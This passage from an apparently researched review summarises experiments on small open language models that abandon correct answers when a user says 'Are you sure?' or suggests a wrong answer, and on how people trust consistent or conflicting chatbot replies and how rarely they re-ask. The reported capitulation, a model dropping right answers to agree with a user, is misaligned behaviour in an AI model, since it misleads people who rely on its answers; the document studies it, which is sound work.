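Lee asked four open models multiple-choice questions, then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write up to 1,024 tokens in reply, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. At those rates, the follow-up raises accuracy if the model starts below the break-even point of 76%. Qwen3-4B started at 66% and gained 5.7 points. When it could write only 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance.

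By this formula, a challenge is riskier with a better model because the model has many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. If 95% of first answers are right and a challenge corrects half of the wrong ones, accuracy falls if the model abandons more than about 2.6% of its right answers.

In the longer Qwen3-4B runs, answers that the model kept after the challenge were right at least 75% of the time, compared with 66% of all first answers. When it switched, the new answer was right at most 62% of the time. So the model keeping its answer is mild evidence that the answer is right, and a switch is a reason to check elsewhere rather than trust the new answer.

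Other experiments found much more damage. Tran's version of the challenge, "I think that's wrong", made Qwen2.5-7B abandon 71 of its 119 right answers and correct only 12 of its 81 wrong ones, which cut accuracy from 59.5% to 30%. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) challenged two even smaller models in four ways. The models changed 42 to 43% of their right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 13% of their errors. At those rates, a challenge helps only if fewer than a quarter of the first answers were right.

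Reply length probably explains some of the difference, since Tran asked for brief answers. It can't explain all of it, because even with short replies Lee's models abandoned no more than 17% of their right answers. Lee's models also chose from four listed options, while the others had to produce their own answers. The wording of the challenge matters too: Aamir and Bin Adil found that one of their models changed its answer more often after "Are you sure?" and the other after an emotional appeal.

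Suggesting an answer is riskier than expressing doubt, at least for someone who hopes for a particular reply. When Tran stated a plausible wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B lost 77 of its 119 right answers. Someone who writes "I read that these are fine together" may get a wrong yes faster than someone who keeps opening fresh chats. If so, the earlier figure of 49% within three tries could be far too low.

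All three studies of pushback used factual or exam questions and small open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Leading chatbots may give in to pushback less often, and they usually write longer replies, which helped in Lee's experiment. The formula still applies to them, but c and k must be measured on those models, using questions that ask for advice.

### How people react to conflicting answers

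A warning helps only if the person notices it and acts on it. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) had 252 people read one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany. Participants answered the question before reading and gave a final answer afterward.

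When all the passages a person saw named the same country, 54 of the 57 people who had first given a different answer switched to it. These included 18 of the 19 people who had started with the right answer and read only wrong passages. Disagreement among the passages made people less likely to switch, but when three passages split two to one, 38 of 54 people still switched to the majority answer. One explained that they were confident because two of the three passages named Germany.

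Conflicting passages also made people think less of the AI's ability and helped them answer questions about the text. The benefit was clear with two passages but not with three. People did worse on the main question when the first passage was wrong, which suggests that a later right answer doesn't fully undo an earlier wrong one.

Contradictions inside a single answer have a similar effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that the 308 participants in their experiment agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. These contradictions occurred naturally in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, so other features of those answers may have contributed to the difference. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities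 People Attribute* (2025) describes a later experiment that varied consistency deliberately. Participants again relied less on inconsistent responses, but still relied on them 62% of the time.

Agreement among answers increases people's trust, whether or not the answers are reliable. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people at a university one or ten of GPT-4's answers to the same question. Questionnaire responses did not differ significantly, which is unsurprising with so few people, but in interviews several participants took similar answers as a sign of reliability. One saw variety in the answers as proof that the model knew a lot.

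A logic puzzle from that study shows the danger. It asks which of three girls has an elder brother, and the answer can't be Keira, because she is the oldest in her family. Eight of the ten answers still began by naming her, though several later contradicted themselves. Someone who read only the opening lines of three of the ten answers, chosen at random, would have a 47% chance of seeing Keira named in all three.

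### How often people ask again

Few records show how often people repeat a question. *WaLLM* (2025) describes the logs of 17,522 interactions between 96 people and a WhatsApp chatbot. About 9% of the chatbot's responses were unacceptable, mostly on topics such as current news, products and local information. After nearly two thirds of these, the researchers found no sign of doubt, such as a correction, a reworded question or a request for a new response. Most of these unchallenged errors came well into a person's use of the chatbot, so inexperience explains few of them.

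After most bad answers in those logs, then, people did not ask again. This supports using single-sample accuracy to describe the answers people receive, though the figure comes from one small group and covers few of the errors that would matter in medicine or law. People also can't challenge an error they don't recognise.

A well-presented answer may make people even less likely to ask again. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people could write a follow-up question to the AI, although they never saw a reply. They wrote one 71.4% of the time after a correct answer with no explanation or sources, 28.2% of the time when it had an explanation, and 12.7% when it had both. Explanations also made people more likely to accept wrong answers, so a well-presented wrong answer can discourage the follow-up question that might have exposed the error.

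Follow-up questions don't always help. Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions, then had them try again with suggested prompts such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". The participants submitted the same answer in 44 of 47 cases and replaced a wrong answer with a right one in the other three. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, and one reason they gave for the rise was seeing ChatGPT repeat itself. Checking sources seemed more useful. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer in eleven cases where ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those they had looked at a source.

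None of these studies counts people who keep asking until they get permission. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) gives examples from real chat logs of people who repeat a request without saying what was wrong with the first response, but these concern wallpaper designs and summer-camp themes. A chatbot company's logs would show how often someone asks about the same medicines again after a warning, how many times they try, and whether they stop once the chatbot says yes. Without those numbers, an evaluator can calculate the risk to a person who asks three times or ten, but not how many such people there are.
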